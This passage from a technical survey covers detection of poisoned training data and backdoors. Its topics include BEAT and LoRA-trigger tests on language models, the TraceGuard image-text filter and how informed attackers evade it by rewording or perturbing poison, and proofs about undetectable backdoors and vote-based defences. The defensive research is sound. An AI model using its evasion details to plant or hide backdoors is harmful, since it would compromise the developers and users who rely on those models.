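Older detectors still do poorly when people who design attacks test them. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) introduces an attack on malware classifiers. It exploits disagreements between the classifiers and the antivirus software that supplies their training labels. The poisoned files are working programs that look much like normal training data to the classifier. With one source of labels and no defence, the attack succeeded 92.1 percent of the time on average. The researchers tried six defences, including spectral signatures, SCAn and two of the filters that Koh and colleagues had studied, and let the filters remove 5 percent of each class. In the best reported cases, filtering by training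 error cut the success rate to 55.0 percent for one classifier, and SCAn cut it to 66.7 percent for another. The success rate stayed high for most combinations of classifier and defence.

### Language models and recordings

Cluster detectors suit data with a limited number of labels. Pretraining text has no labels, so there is no obvious class to search. The poison can also be extremely rare, as in the largest gibberish experiment, where the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the corpus. Even if those documents sat 10 standard deviations from the clean ones, they would raise the variance in that direction only from 1 to about 1.00016. A developer would have to group similar documents first, and a detector could find the poison only if much of it landed in one small group.

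Some detectors for language models therefore examine behaviour instead. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents BEAT, which looks for backdoors that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. It joins each incoming message to a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. If the message contains the trigger, the model refuses less often. BEAT's area under the curve (guessing would score 50 percent) stayed above 99 percent when the attacker used only 10 poisoned examples. But BEAT can detect only backdoors that affect refusals, so it misses those that produce gibberish and probably many that involve hidden commands. Its developers say it might also miss a trigger that consists of an unusual sentence structure, because joining the message to other text could stop the trigger from working.

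*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests adapters, small files of extra weights that change how a language model behaves. The researchers put 21 phrases in front of requests and measured how strongly each one activated the hidden behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Poisoned training examples | Highest score | Average of the three highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
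| 5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Five examples were too few to create a backdoor, so the low score in that row is correct. The 21 phrases included the real trigger, which a developer normally wouldn't know. But the three highest scores averaged 0.97, so at least two other phrases must have scored around 0.9 or higher. The backdoor had spread to similar phrases, so a tester who guessed only the trigger's general style could have found it. However, five of the phrases imitated citations of internet standards, and a tester with no idea of the style might not have tried any of those.

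Developers can run spectral signatures on sound classifiers without changes, as they can on image classifiers, because a dataset of spoken commands has labels and the trained network produces embeddings. Transcribed speech, like pretraining text, has no classes, since nearly every recording contains a different sentence. STEP doesn't need a cluster, but its developers haven't tested it against an informed attacker.

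### What a sound adaptive test must include

Anyone testing a detector has to assume that the attacker knows everything about it, including its thresholds. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may know less, but argue that a defender should be safe even from one who knows everything. Li and colleagues follow this rule when they test their own filter. Testers should also say what the attacker controls. Tan and Shokri's attack, for example, requires control of training, so testing a detector against it can't show whether the detector would stop poisoned web pages.

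A test of a detector must use an attack that targets the assumption the detector depends on. The BEAT paper simulated an informed attacker by reducing the number of poisoned examples from 40 to 10, which is a weak test. Qi and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison, using the ordinary faint-pattern attack, and SPECTRE still caught 84 percent of it when only 50 pictures were poisoned. SPECTRE failed only when the attacker changed how the network learned the trigger, so a test that varied only the amount of poison would have made it look robust. Tests should still vary the amount of poison widely, because detectors can fail at low rates and some disguises fail at high ones.

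Recall alone can mislead, so the tester has to retrain on the cleaned data and measure the attack again. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, spectral signatures removed 63.5 percent of the poison from one of the earlier attacks and 62.9 percent from another. The first attack's success rate fell from 95.3 to 1.1 percent, while the second's barely changed, at 96.4 percent.

A comparison with random removal would have shown that the recall in Tan and Shokri's experiment was worthless. A detector also needs to be tested on clean data, because most developers' data will contain little or no poison. When Qi and colleagues ran this test, spectral signatures discarded 15 percent of the clean data, SPECTRE discarded 1.5 percent, and the other two detectors discarded none.

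A detector's test results should include what the attacker gave up to evade it. A detector that forces the attacker to control four times as many pictures and accept a success rate of 57 percent instead of 89 has some value, even if its recall is zero. Developers who test their own detector may stop looking for attacks too early. Qi and colleagues published their code, so later developers can at least start from attacks that someone else designed. If those attacks fail, a better one may still exist, whereas a proof like the one for RobustRAG's vote covers every attack within its stated limit.

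## TraceGuard, a filter for image-text training data tested against informed attackers

Qi and colleagues' attackers evaded the cluster detectors by breaking up the cluster, which their attack didn't need. Li and colleagues built TraceGuard, a filter for image-text training data, to look for patterns they think an attacker can't give up. A few hundred poisoned pairs can change a model trained on 100,000 pairs only if their effects on training add up. Li and colleagues argue that this requires the poisoned pairs to share a pattern, such as a trigger, a repeated phrase or a consistent link between two concepts. TraceGuard searches the whole dataset for signs of such patterns before training begins.

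### Why poison has to share a pattern

Let $J$ measure how strongly a model shows the attacker's intended behaviour. Li and colleagues write the increase caused by poisoning as

$$\Delta J = R+\varepsilon\sum_{z} I(z)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate, $I(z)$ is the combined contribution of the poisoned examples that share pattern $z$, and $R$ is whatever the approximation leaves out. Suppose the attack needs an increase of at least $\kappa$, and $R$ alone is too small to provide it. If there are $n$ patterns, at least one of them must satisfy

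$$I(z)\ge\frac{\kappa-|R|}{\varepsilon\, n}$$

A pattern contributes more when more poisoned examples share it and when the training updates from those examples reinforce each other. Updates from two examples reinforce each other when the network represents the examples similarly and both push its output in the same direction.

This is a much weaker result than the proof for RobustRAG's vote. The more patterns the attacker divides the poison among, the less each one has to contribute. The formula also describes the model under attack, but TraceGuard examines the data with a separate, public CLIP model, in which the pattern may not stand out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation doesn't guarantee detection and treat it as a prediction to test.

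### Six measurements for every pair

Suppose an attacker has captioned a photograph of a dog "a ripe banana on a table". The ten most similar photographs in the dataset show dogs and have captions about dogs, so the banana caption fits badly among them. TraceGuard measures this as neighbour support:

$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in \mathcal{N}_x(i)}\langle e_y(y_i),\,e_y(y_j)\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_x(i)$ is the set of the $k=10$ pictures closest to picture $i$, $e_y$ gives the embedding of a text, and the angle brackets denote cosine similarity. The banana caption might have an average similarity of 0.2 to the captions of the neighbouring pictures, while an accurate caption would average 0.7. A second measurement finds the ten most similar captions and compares their pictures.

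Neighbour disagreement compares two ways of finding related image-text pairs. The first starts from one pair, finds others with similar images, and then finds pairs whose texts are similar to theirs. The second matches texts first and then images. For an unpoisoned photograph of a dog, both should lead mostly to dogs. The support gap measures how much less alike a pair and its neighbours are in one medium than in the other.

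The last two measurements concern phrases. Text-span frequency is the share of the dataset that contains the pair's most common phrase:

$$F(i)=\max_{z\in A(i)}\frac{\text{number of texts containing } z}{\text{number of pairs in the dataset}}$$

where $A(i)$ is the set of short phrases in text $i$. A phrase that appears in 300 of 100,000 texts has a frequency of 0.003. Harmless phrases can be far more common than that, so a high value is suspicious only alongside other evidence. Erasure gain shows what happens when TraceGuard deletes one phrase at a time and recalculates neighbour support. If deleting "ripe banana" makes the caption fit the dog pictures much better, that phrase may be part of an attack.

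To test their prediction, Li and colleagues weakened five attacks without changing the share of poisoned pairs. The stronger the attack, the further its poison lay from clean data on these measurements. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of clean pairs, neighbour disagreement caught 90 percent of the successful Shadowcast poison. At the same threshold, the best single measurement caught only 28 percent of the poison from BadCLIP, a backdoor with an optimised visual trigger. The results fit the theory, but none of these attacks was designed to keep the measurements normal.

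### Choosing how much to remove

TraceGuard converts the measurements to ranks and combines them into five rankings of the dataset:

- both directions of neighbour support, combined by their geometric mean
- neighbour disagreement alone
- the higher of a pair's positions for erasure gain and text-span frequency
- the higher of its positions for erasure gain and the support gap
- its highest position on any of the six measurements

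Averaging all six could hide a pair that stands out on only one, though it would be simpler. When Li and colleagues tried averaging against five attacks, the attack success rates stayed between 24 and 100 percent. TraceGuard removed the same number of pairs and left success rates of 0 to 3.2 percent.

For each pair, TraceGuard counts how many of the five rankings place it in their top 10 percent. It chooses a main ranking whose top pairs also have high counts, then decides how much of that ranking to select. It considers eleven shares of the dataset, from 1 to 70 percent. For each share $p$, the contrast $c(p)$ is the average count among the selected pairs minus the average among the rest. TraceGuard selects

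$$p^{\star}=\arg\max_{p}\;p\,\big(c(p)-2\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(p)\ge 1$$

The table uses invented counts for five of the shares. A tenth of the pairs are in the top 10 percent of each ranking, so the count averages 0.5 over the whole dataset.

| Share selected | Average count, selected | Average count, rest | Contrast | $p\,(c-2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 | 0.46 | 4.04 | 0.020 |
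| 2% | 4.2 | 0.42 | 3.78 | 0.036 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 0.34 | 3.26 | 0.063 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.29 | 2.11 | 0.011 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.150 |

The top 1 percent has the sharpest contrast, but the rule is weighted towards larger selections as long as the contrast stays well above 2, so the result is 5 percent. The developer doesn't have to supply a poison rate.

TraceGuard may then revise this selection. If a phrase recurs among the selected pairs but is rare in the dataset, TraceGuard can instead remove every pair that contains it. If the measurements drop sharply after the top few pairs, it can narrow the selection to those pairs. Among the alternatives that qualify, it uses the one with the greatest contrast. On MP-Nav, an attack that carefully chooses which concepts and pictures to poison, these steps raised recall from 5 to 100 percent and cut the false positive rate from 20.1 to 4.4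 percent.

If no alternative qualifies, TraceGuard removes the provisional selection. If none of the eleven shares had enough contrast, it removes the top 1 percent. The procedure therefore always removes some data, even from a clean dataset.

### Results on nineteen attacks

Li and colleagues reproduced 19 attacks at the poison rates from the original work and compared TraceGuard with three other filters. The similarity score flags pairs whose picture and caption have dissimilar CLIP embeddings. VDC uses vision-language models to look for contradictions between a picture and its text. The table shows eight of the attacks and the averages over all 19.

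| Attack | Recall, similarity score | Recall, VDC | Recall, TraceGuard | False positive rate, TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Backdoor | 97.4% | 98.4% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Targeted Poisoning | 100% | 32.0% | 100% | 4.8% |
| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 3.6% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% | 91.3% | 4.1% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% | 100% | 4.7% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 74.7% | 100% | 5.3% |
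| Shadowcast | 0% | 14.0% | 100% | 7.4% |
| BadMLLM | 6.5% | 11.6% | 99.5% | 16.2% |
| Average over 19 attacks | 36.5% | 46.9% | 98.4% | 5.4% |

VDC had the next-highest average recall, but it also removed 23.0 percent of clean pairs. The similarity score removed only 4.6 percent.

In Carlini and Terzis's attacks, Patch Backdoor and Targeted Poisoning, the picture and caption plainly disagree. The similarity score catches nearly all of that poison with little downside, so a developer worried only about crude attacks has little need for a more complicated filter. The score caught none of Shadowcast's poison, because those altered pictures still match their captions. TraceGuard caught all of it by comparing each pair with its neighbours.

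When models were trained on the filtered data, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time. Two of the 19 hardly worked even without a filter, with success rates of 0.02 and 4.4 percent, so they provide little evidence of protection. For BadCLIP++, the success rate was 4.2 percent after filtering with TraceGuard, compared with 88.8 percent when the same number of pairs was removed at random.

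The third rival, from Huang, Erfani and colleagues' *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, looks for pairs whose embeddings lie in unusually sparse neighbourhoods. In the TraceGuard comparison, it had an average recall of only 7.4 percent, with a false positive rate of 3.8 percent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, got far better results from it. At a threshold low enough to catch all the poison, it flagged 7.9 percent of clean pairs on average over nine attacks. On BadCLIP, which both teams tested, Chen and colleagues' version caught all the poison with a false positive rate of 8.7 percent, while in the TraceGuard comparison it caught 13.2 percent with a rate of 5.0 percent. Differences in thresholds, datasets and poison rates may explain some of this gap, but TraceGuard's lead over at least this rival could well be smaller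 than it looks.

Chen and colleagues also developed a filter called CASCADE. It takes the 100 pairs with the worst mismatch between picture and caption as a sample of the attacker's wording, then looks for other captions that resemble them. At a poison rate of 0.5 percent (about 15,000 pairs if they used all of Conceptual Captions 3M), it flagged 5.8 percent of clean pairs on average when set to catch all the poison. Choosing that setting requires knowing which pairs are poisoned, so a developer would probably do worse. The attacks in their tests also used template captions with the target's name filled in, which suits a method that looks for similar wording. Nobody seems to have compared CASCADE with TraceGuard directly.

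The TraceGuard paper is a preprint from September 2026. Li and colleagues promise to release their code once the paper is accepted, and as of October 2026 no one else seems to have replicated their results.

### How 91 percent recall left an attack working

*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that gives pictures natural-sounding captions about a different subject. The attacker prefers captions whose background details suit the false subject, and uses a text generator to produce more of them. TraceGuard caught 91.3 percent of this poison, yet the attack's success rate rose from 93.1 to 94.0 percent.

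The reported percentages are consistent with 900 poisoned pairs among roughly 100,000, so TraceGuard would have missed about 78. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on each of several versions of the data.

| Pairs removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| TraceGuard's selection | 91.7% |
| Only the poison that TraceGuard caught | 79.0% |
| All the poison | 1.6% |
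| Random clean pairs | 94.4% |

The 78 missed pairs were evidently enough for the attack to keep working. Carlini and Terzis sometimes needed only three pairs to redirect a single photograph, and Yao and colleagues discuss attacks that use 30 captions per class. Removing clean pairs may also have helped the attacker by taking away examples that contradicted the poison. However, each row comes from a single training run, so the difference between 79.0 and 91.7 percent could be partly chance.

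The similarity score would have caught about 843 of the 900 poisoned pairs and VDC about 844. But the similarity score cut the attack's success by 46 percentage points, while VDC didn't reduce it. The attack's success therefore seems to depend on which poisoned pairs remain as well as how many, although differences between training runs could also have contributed to the gap. RoCLIP, which changes the training method instead of filtering the data, cut this attack's success by 93 points and lowered normal accuracy by 18 points. This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' report that their attack gets past RoCLIP.

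### When the attacker knows about TraceGuard

Li and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew exactly how TraceGuard works. These attackers could reword the poisoned text in two, four or eight ways so that no single phrase recurred as often, slightly alter the images to bring each image-text pair closer to its neighbours, or do both. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Attack and disguise | Success without filter | Recall | Success after filter |
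|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings | 87.3% | 100% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++, altered pictures | 8.8% | 99.7% | 9.4% |
| BadCLIP++, altered pictures and four wordings | 8.1% | 1.0% | 10.2% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, eight wordings | 11.5% | 29.3% | 28.8% |

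Rewording alone did little to help BadCLIP++ evade the filter. Altering the pictures as well cut recall to 1 percent, but the resulting attack rarely worked even without a filter. Li and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that hiding the pattern makes an attack less effective, but they caution that it doesn't prove every disguise must do so.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the third row, altering the pictures alone had already reduced the attack's success to 8.8 percent, while TraceGuard still caught almost all the poison. The alterations may have damaged the visual trigger, and an attacker who designed the trigger and the disguise together might keep more of the attack's strength. The simulated attacker also made only 40 rounds of adjustments to each picture, from two starting points.

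Text-Guided Backdoor targets searches that combine a picture with words, and uses an ordinary word as its trigger. Using two wordings cut the filter's recall from 100 to 12.7 percent, with no sign that the attack became weaker. After filtering, it succeeded 16.5 percent of the time, about ten times as often as the original attack. Results varied a lot between runs, so the small rise in success without a filter, from 26.5 to 33.9 percent, means little. With eight wordings, the attack did better on average after filtering than before. The drop in recall is much clearer than these differences in success, and the attacker only had to do some rewriting to cause it.

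Chen and colleagues tested CASCADE in a similar way, with more varied captions and triggers optimised to make the pictures resemble the target. To catch all the poison, CASCADE then had to flag up to 11.4 percent of clean pairs, about twice as many as before. This is encouraging, although their attacker and measure of success differ from those in the TraceGuard tests.

### Other datasets, mixtures and encoders

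TraceGuard can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. Li and colleagues varied the poison rate for four attacks by drawing new samples of clean and poisoned pairs. At a poison rate of 20 percent, TraceGuard removed all the BadCLIP++ poison. At the four nonzero rates they tested below 5 percent, it removed none of that poison, even though it discarded 10 percent of the data each time.

This is hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ poison at what appears to be a much lower rate. The recall figures there fit 300 poisoned pairs in about 100,000, or 0.3 percent. TraceGuard's success evidently depended on something about that dataset besides the amount of poison. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which introduced the attack, reports that its poison evaded filters better than that of rival attacks because it mixes so closely with clean data. If the poison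 barely stands out, a small change in the data could be enough to make the filter miss it.

More poison doesn't always make detection easier. For the Concept-Guided Backdoor attack, whose trigger is an ordinary concept in a picture, recall fell from 100 percent at a poison rate of 10 percent to 3.4 percent at 20 percent.

TraceGuard also missed poison when attacks were combined. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs with 600 poisoned ones, divided equally among four attacks, it caught at least 90 percent of the poison from three of them but less than 1 percent from BadCLIP++. When the 600 came from only BadCLIP++ and Patch Backdoor, it caught all the BadCLIP++ poison but just 4.7 percent of the Patch Backdoor poison, which even the similarity score detects easily. TraceGuard selects one suspicious set and never merges the alternatives, so an informed attacker could presumably plant an obvious attack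 as a decoy, though nobody has reported testing this.

The choice of encoder matters even more. Li and colleagues repeated the detection tests on all 19 attacks with four other public models in place of the default, keeping every other setting the same. They don't highlight the averages, but readers can calculate them from the results for each attack.

| Encoder | Average recall | Average false positive rate |
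|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 6.4% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.4% | 5.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.3% | 12.7% |
| SigLIP Base | 28.1% | 9.1% |

For Shadowcast, recall fell from 100 percent with the default encoder to 3 percent with the closely related CLIP ViT-B/16. TraceGuard's developers kept the settings fixed across attacks, which guards against tuning them to each one, but the settings may still suit the default encoder unusually well. A developer could try adjusting them for another encoder, but would struggle to tell whether the adjustment had worked without known poison to test on. The headline recall of 98.4 percent is best read as a result for one encoder on one set of published attacks.

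### The cost of removing clean data

Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on four datasets with no added poison. It removed 5 to 10 percent of each single-source dataset and 20 percent of a mixture of four sources. Removing a large share of a dataset is therefore not evidence of an attack, and the researchers warn against treating it as proof that a contributor acted maliciously.

The losses were also uneven across sources. The mixture contained equal numbers of pairs from each source, but TraceGuard removed 41.4 percent of those from Conceptual Captions and 5.7 percent of those from one part of COCO. A developer who combined several sources could unintentionally change the balance of subjects and writing styles. Pairs on rare subjects may be especially likely to be removed, because they can look unusual for harmless reasons.

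Losing a random 5 percent of a huge dataset would probably do little harm, since in the DataComp experiments a quarter of the pool gave nearly the same accuracy as all of it. Some models trained after TraceGuard's filtering did get worse at their normal task, with accuracy falling by 18.8 percentage points in the Shadowcast test and 14.2 in the MP-Nav test. But the loss of clean pairs doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers removed only the poison from the Shadowcast data, accuracy fell just as far, from 90.2 to about 70 percent. The poisoned pairs had apparently helped the model with its normal task as well as teaching it the attack.

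The filtering steps that Li and colleagues timed took roughly three to four hours on the largest dataset, which has about 592,000 pairs, using a machine with high-end graphics cards. That is short compared with the time it takes to train a large model, and the filtering time didn't grow much faster than the dataset.

### One thousand poisoned pairs in a million

Suppose 1,000 pairs in a dataset of one million are poisoned, a poison rate of 0.1 percent, and TraceGuard performs at its average rates:

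$$1{,}000\times 0.984 = 984 \text{ poisoned pairs removed}$$

$$999{,}000\times 0.054 \approx 54{,}000 \text{ clean pairs removed}$$

Only about 1.8 percent of the removed pairs would be poisoned. The filter may still be useful to a developer who can discard 5 percent of the data without reviewing it, since removing the same number of pairs at random would catch only about 55 poisoned ones. But having people check all 55,000 flagged pairs to recover the clean ones would be impractical. The 16 poisoned pairs left behind could also be enough for an attack on a single photograph.

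TraceGuard might not perform this well at so low a rate. Its smallest provisional selection is 1 percent of the dataset, or 10,000 pairs, so at least nine tenths of it would be clean even if the ranking were perfect. The clean pairs would dilute the contrast that TraceGuard uses to choose its cut. A phrase shared by all 1,000 poisoned pairs would appear in only about a tenth of the selection, which might be too little for TraceGuard to act on. Recall can fall to zero even at rates well above 0.1 percent, as it did with BadCLIP++. The false positive rate could also be higher than 5.4 percent, especially if the million pairs came from several sources.

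Real attackers might use even less poison. Huang and colleagues state that poisoning 0.01 percent of the training pairs, or 100 in a million, is enough to put a backdoor in CLIP.

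## Proofs about undetectable backdoors and guaranteed training

The evidence for TraceGuard comes mostly from experiments, but researchers have also proved that certain backdoors are impossible to detect and that certain ways of training protect a model's answers from a limited amount of poison. Both kinds of proof are easy to misapply because they rest on very different assumptions about what the attacker controls.

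### A backdoor that checks signatures

Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, so it can sell approvals to applicants. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the company could do this without the bank finding out.

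Their simpler method uses a digital signature. The company adds to the model a component that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer; otherwise the model behaves exactly as before. Only the company holds the private key needed to sign an application, so the bank has no practical way to find one that activates the backdoor. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, which digital signatures require anyway.

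An engineer who examined the model's weights might notice the extra component, because this method isn't designed to hide it. More training wouldn't necessarily remove it, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights, leaves the network unchanged.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

Their other method hides the backdoor even from someone who can see all the weights and training data. It applies to networks with a single layer of random features, which training never changes. Feature $i$ of an input $x$ is

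$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

where $g_i$ is a list of random weights, $b_i$ is a random offset, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training decides only how much each feature counts. The sign of the weighted sum is the answer, for example plus for "approve" and minus for "reject".

An honest trainer draws the weights from a normal distribution. A dishonest one chooses a secret key $s$ and draws weights that look normal, but for which $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn:

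$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+s\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

The backdoor trigger reverses the sign of every feature, which flips the model's answer. To distinguish the backdoored weights from normally trained ones, a tester would have to solve a lattice problem of the kind that post-quantum signatures such as ML-DSA rely on. The trainer can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, while following the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data.

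Anyone who has both the original and altered versions of an application can subtract one from the other to recover this backdoor's key and reuse it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that people without the key can fool the same network even more effectively, so the key gives its owner no real advantage. The proof also covers only a narrow class of models, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes as single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, whereas developers usually train every layer of a deep network.

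Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks if the first layer is random, compresses the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers must also not magnify or shrink differences too much. With a secret key, the trainer can turn any input into a different one with almost the same output. If the first layer compresses strongly enough, no test can reliably tell the network from an honestly trained one, even with unlimited computing power. A test with that much power could find pairs of inputs with nearly the same output, but honestly trained networks have such pairs too.

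*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models. It uses a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so that nobody can understand how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this approach far from practical, partly because models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled programs too.

### An attacker who supplies only data

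In all these proofs, the attacker trains the model. Someone who posts poisoned web pages can't add a signature checker or choose the random numbers, so the 2022 theorems don't prove that poisoned training data is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, and gave spectral signatures as the reason. Qi and colleagues' experiments later weakened that reason, but they only showed that poisoned data can evade a few detectors, not every possible test.

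The theorems do support warning customers like the bank that good test results, and even a full inspection of the weights, can't prove that an untrusted supplier's model is free of backdoors. A customer who specifies the whole training procedure could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier used them. This doesn't help a customer who hires the supplier for its expertise and so can't specify the procedure.

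In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a limit on attackers who plant a backdoor through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn from these examples which inputs are triggers. A defender who has as many correctly labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule, so an attacker cannot plant a rule this way if it is too hard for such a defender to learn.

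In Kaneko's experiments, attackers fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 triggers, each a sequence of 16 numbers. Such sequences made up a tenth of the training data. When the secret rule depended on the number in one position, the attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86 to 94 percent accuracy and the defenders' models with 85 to 93 percent. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither side's models did better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

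The proof doesn't guarantee that a developer can find a backdoor, because it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, perhaps from investigating an attack. A developer who suspects nothing has no such examples. In a test with triggers made of several phrases, Kaneko collected examples by running an existing search tool on the poisoned model. This worked for up to eight phrases but mostly failed for ten. The proof also excludes attackers who optimise the content of the poisoned examples to carry a secret.

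### A hat on a cat

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues identified a limit on detection that does apply to poisoned data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures tended to classify other things as cats when someone added a hat. But a cat in a hat is a plausible picture and "cat" is its correct label, so a detector that looks only at the data has no basis for deciding whether an attacker put the pictures there or they were in the dataset to begin with.

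Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to change the data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", because of the training pictures already in that class.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector has to assume something about the attack or the clean data. Spectral signatures assumes that poisoned and clean examples have different embeddings. Other detectors assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones. The argument is convincing, though it rests on examples, unlike the cryptographic proofs. Detection can still work, because some assumptions hold for many real attacks. Information from outside the data can also help, such as a signed record showing that one contributor supplied all the cats in hats.

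### Searching for the strongest feature

The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues chose is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature improves the model's performance on others like it:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

Here $g_\phi(k)$ is the model's average performance on examples with feature $\phi$ when the training set contains $k$ of them. A backdoor needs a strong trigger to work with few examples. If a natural feature were stronger, the attacker could use that feature instead, so a detector would have no basis for singling out the planted trigger.

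To estimate strength, the team trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and worked out how each training picture affected the models' answers on every other picture. The detector then searches for a group of pictures that strongly reinforce one another. The team proved that an exact search finds precisely the poisoned pictures if the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough. An exact search takes too long, so they used an approximate one, which the proof doesn't cover.

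The detector was tested on eight attacks, usually by removing the most suspicious 10 percent of the data. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger was between 10.7 and 75.6 percent before the removal and between 83.1 and 85.1 percent after it. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older detector did slightly better on six of the attacks but much worse on one that used correctly labelled poison.

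The assumption failed at first for an attack that poisoned 5 percent of the dataset (2,500 pictures). Half of the dataset contained enough poison that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Training on random 30 percent samples fixed this, but the researchers found the cause by looking at pictures they knew were poisoned. A developer without that knowledge would have to guess the right sample size, and few developers could afford to train 100,000 models of any useful size.

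### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can also limit what poison can do without trying to find it. In partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced for deep networks, the developer takes these steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of $k$ groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group, with a fixed order and fixed random seeds.
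3. Have all the models classify each new input, and choose the answer with the most votes.

The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that adding one example can't move the others to different groups. It doesn't need to be cryptographic. For pictures, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values.

Adding or removing one example therefore changes one group, one model and at most one vote. The worst change takes a vote from the leading answer and gives it to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If the leader has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, then $r$ changes leave a lead of at least $n_1-n_2-2r$, so the answer can't change as long as

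$$r<\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

Suppose 1,000 models classify a photograph of a traffic sign. "Stop" gets 620 votes, "speed limit" gets 180, and the other 200 are spread among other signs. Half the lead is 220, so after 219 poisoned examples "stop" still wins by at least 401 votes to 399. With 220 there could be a tie at 400, which the tie-breaking rule would decide. An attacker who knows the hash can send each poisoned example to a different group, but the calculation already allows for that.

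Changing an existing example counts as removing it and adding a new one, which can affect two groups. The same vote therefore guarantees protection against only 109 changed examples.

The developer can use this calculation even if the dataset is already poisoned. If an attacker added no more than 219 examples, the clean dataset would have produced the same answer. That answer could still be wrong for ordinary reasons. The guarantee also applies only to this photograph, since the vote on the next one may be much closer. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

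### The cost in accuracy and computation

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of added or removed examples that the method tolerates for at least half of the test pictures, counting only pictures that it classifies correctly.

| Dataset | Training pictures | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 (0.75%) |
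| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 (0.85%) |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 (0.05%) |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 (0.01%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 (0.02%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 (0.01%) |

Using more models makes a larger lead possible, but each model then learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes. On handwritten digits, the loss in accuracy is small. On CIFAR-10, even 50 models reached only 70.2 percent accuracy, compared with about 87 percent for the ordinary networks that Khaddaj and colleagues trained. The guarantee covers nine pictures, far fewer than the 150 to 250 poisoned pictures in the CIFAR-10 backdoor experiments by Tran, Qi and their colleagues. Those attacks might still fail against a vote, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

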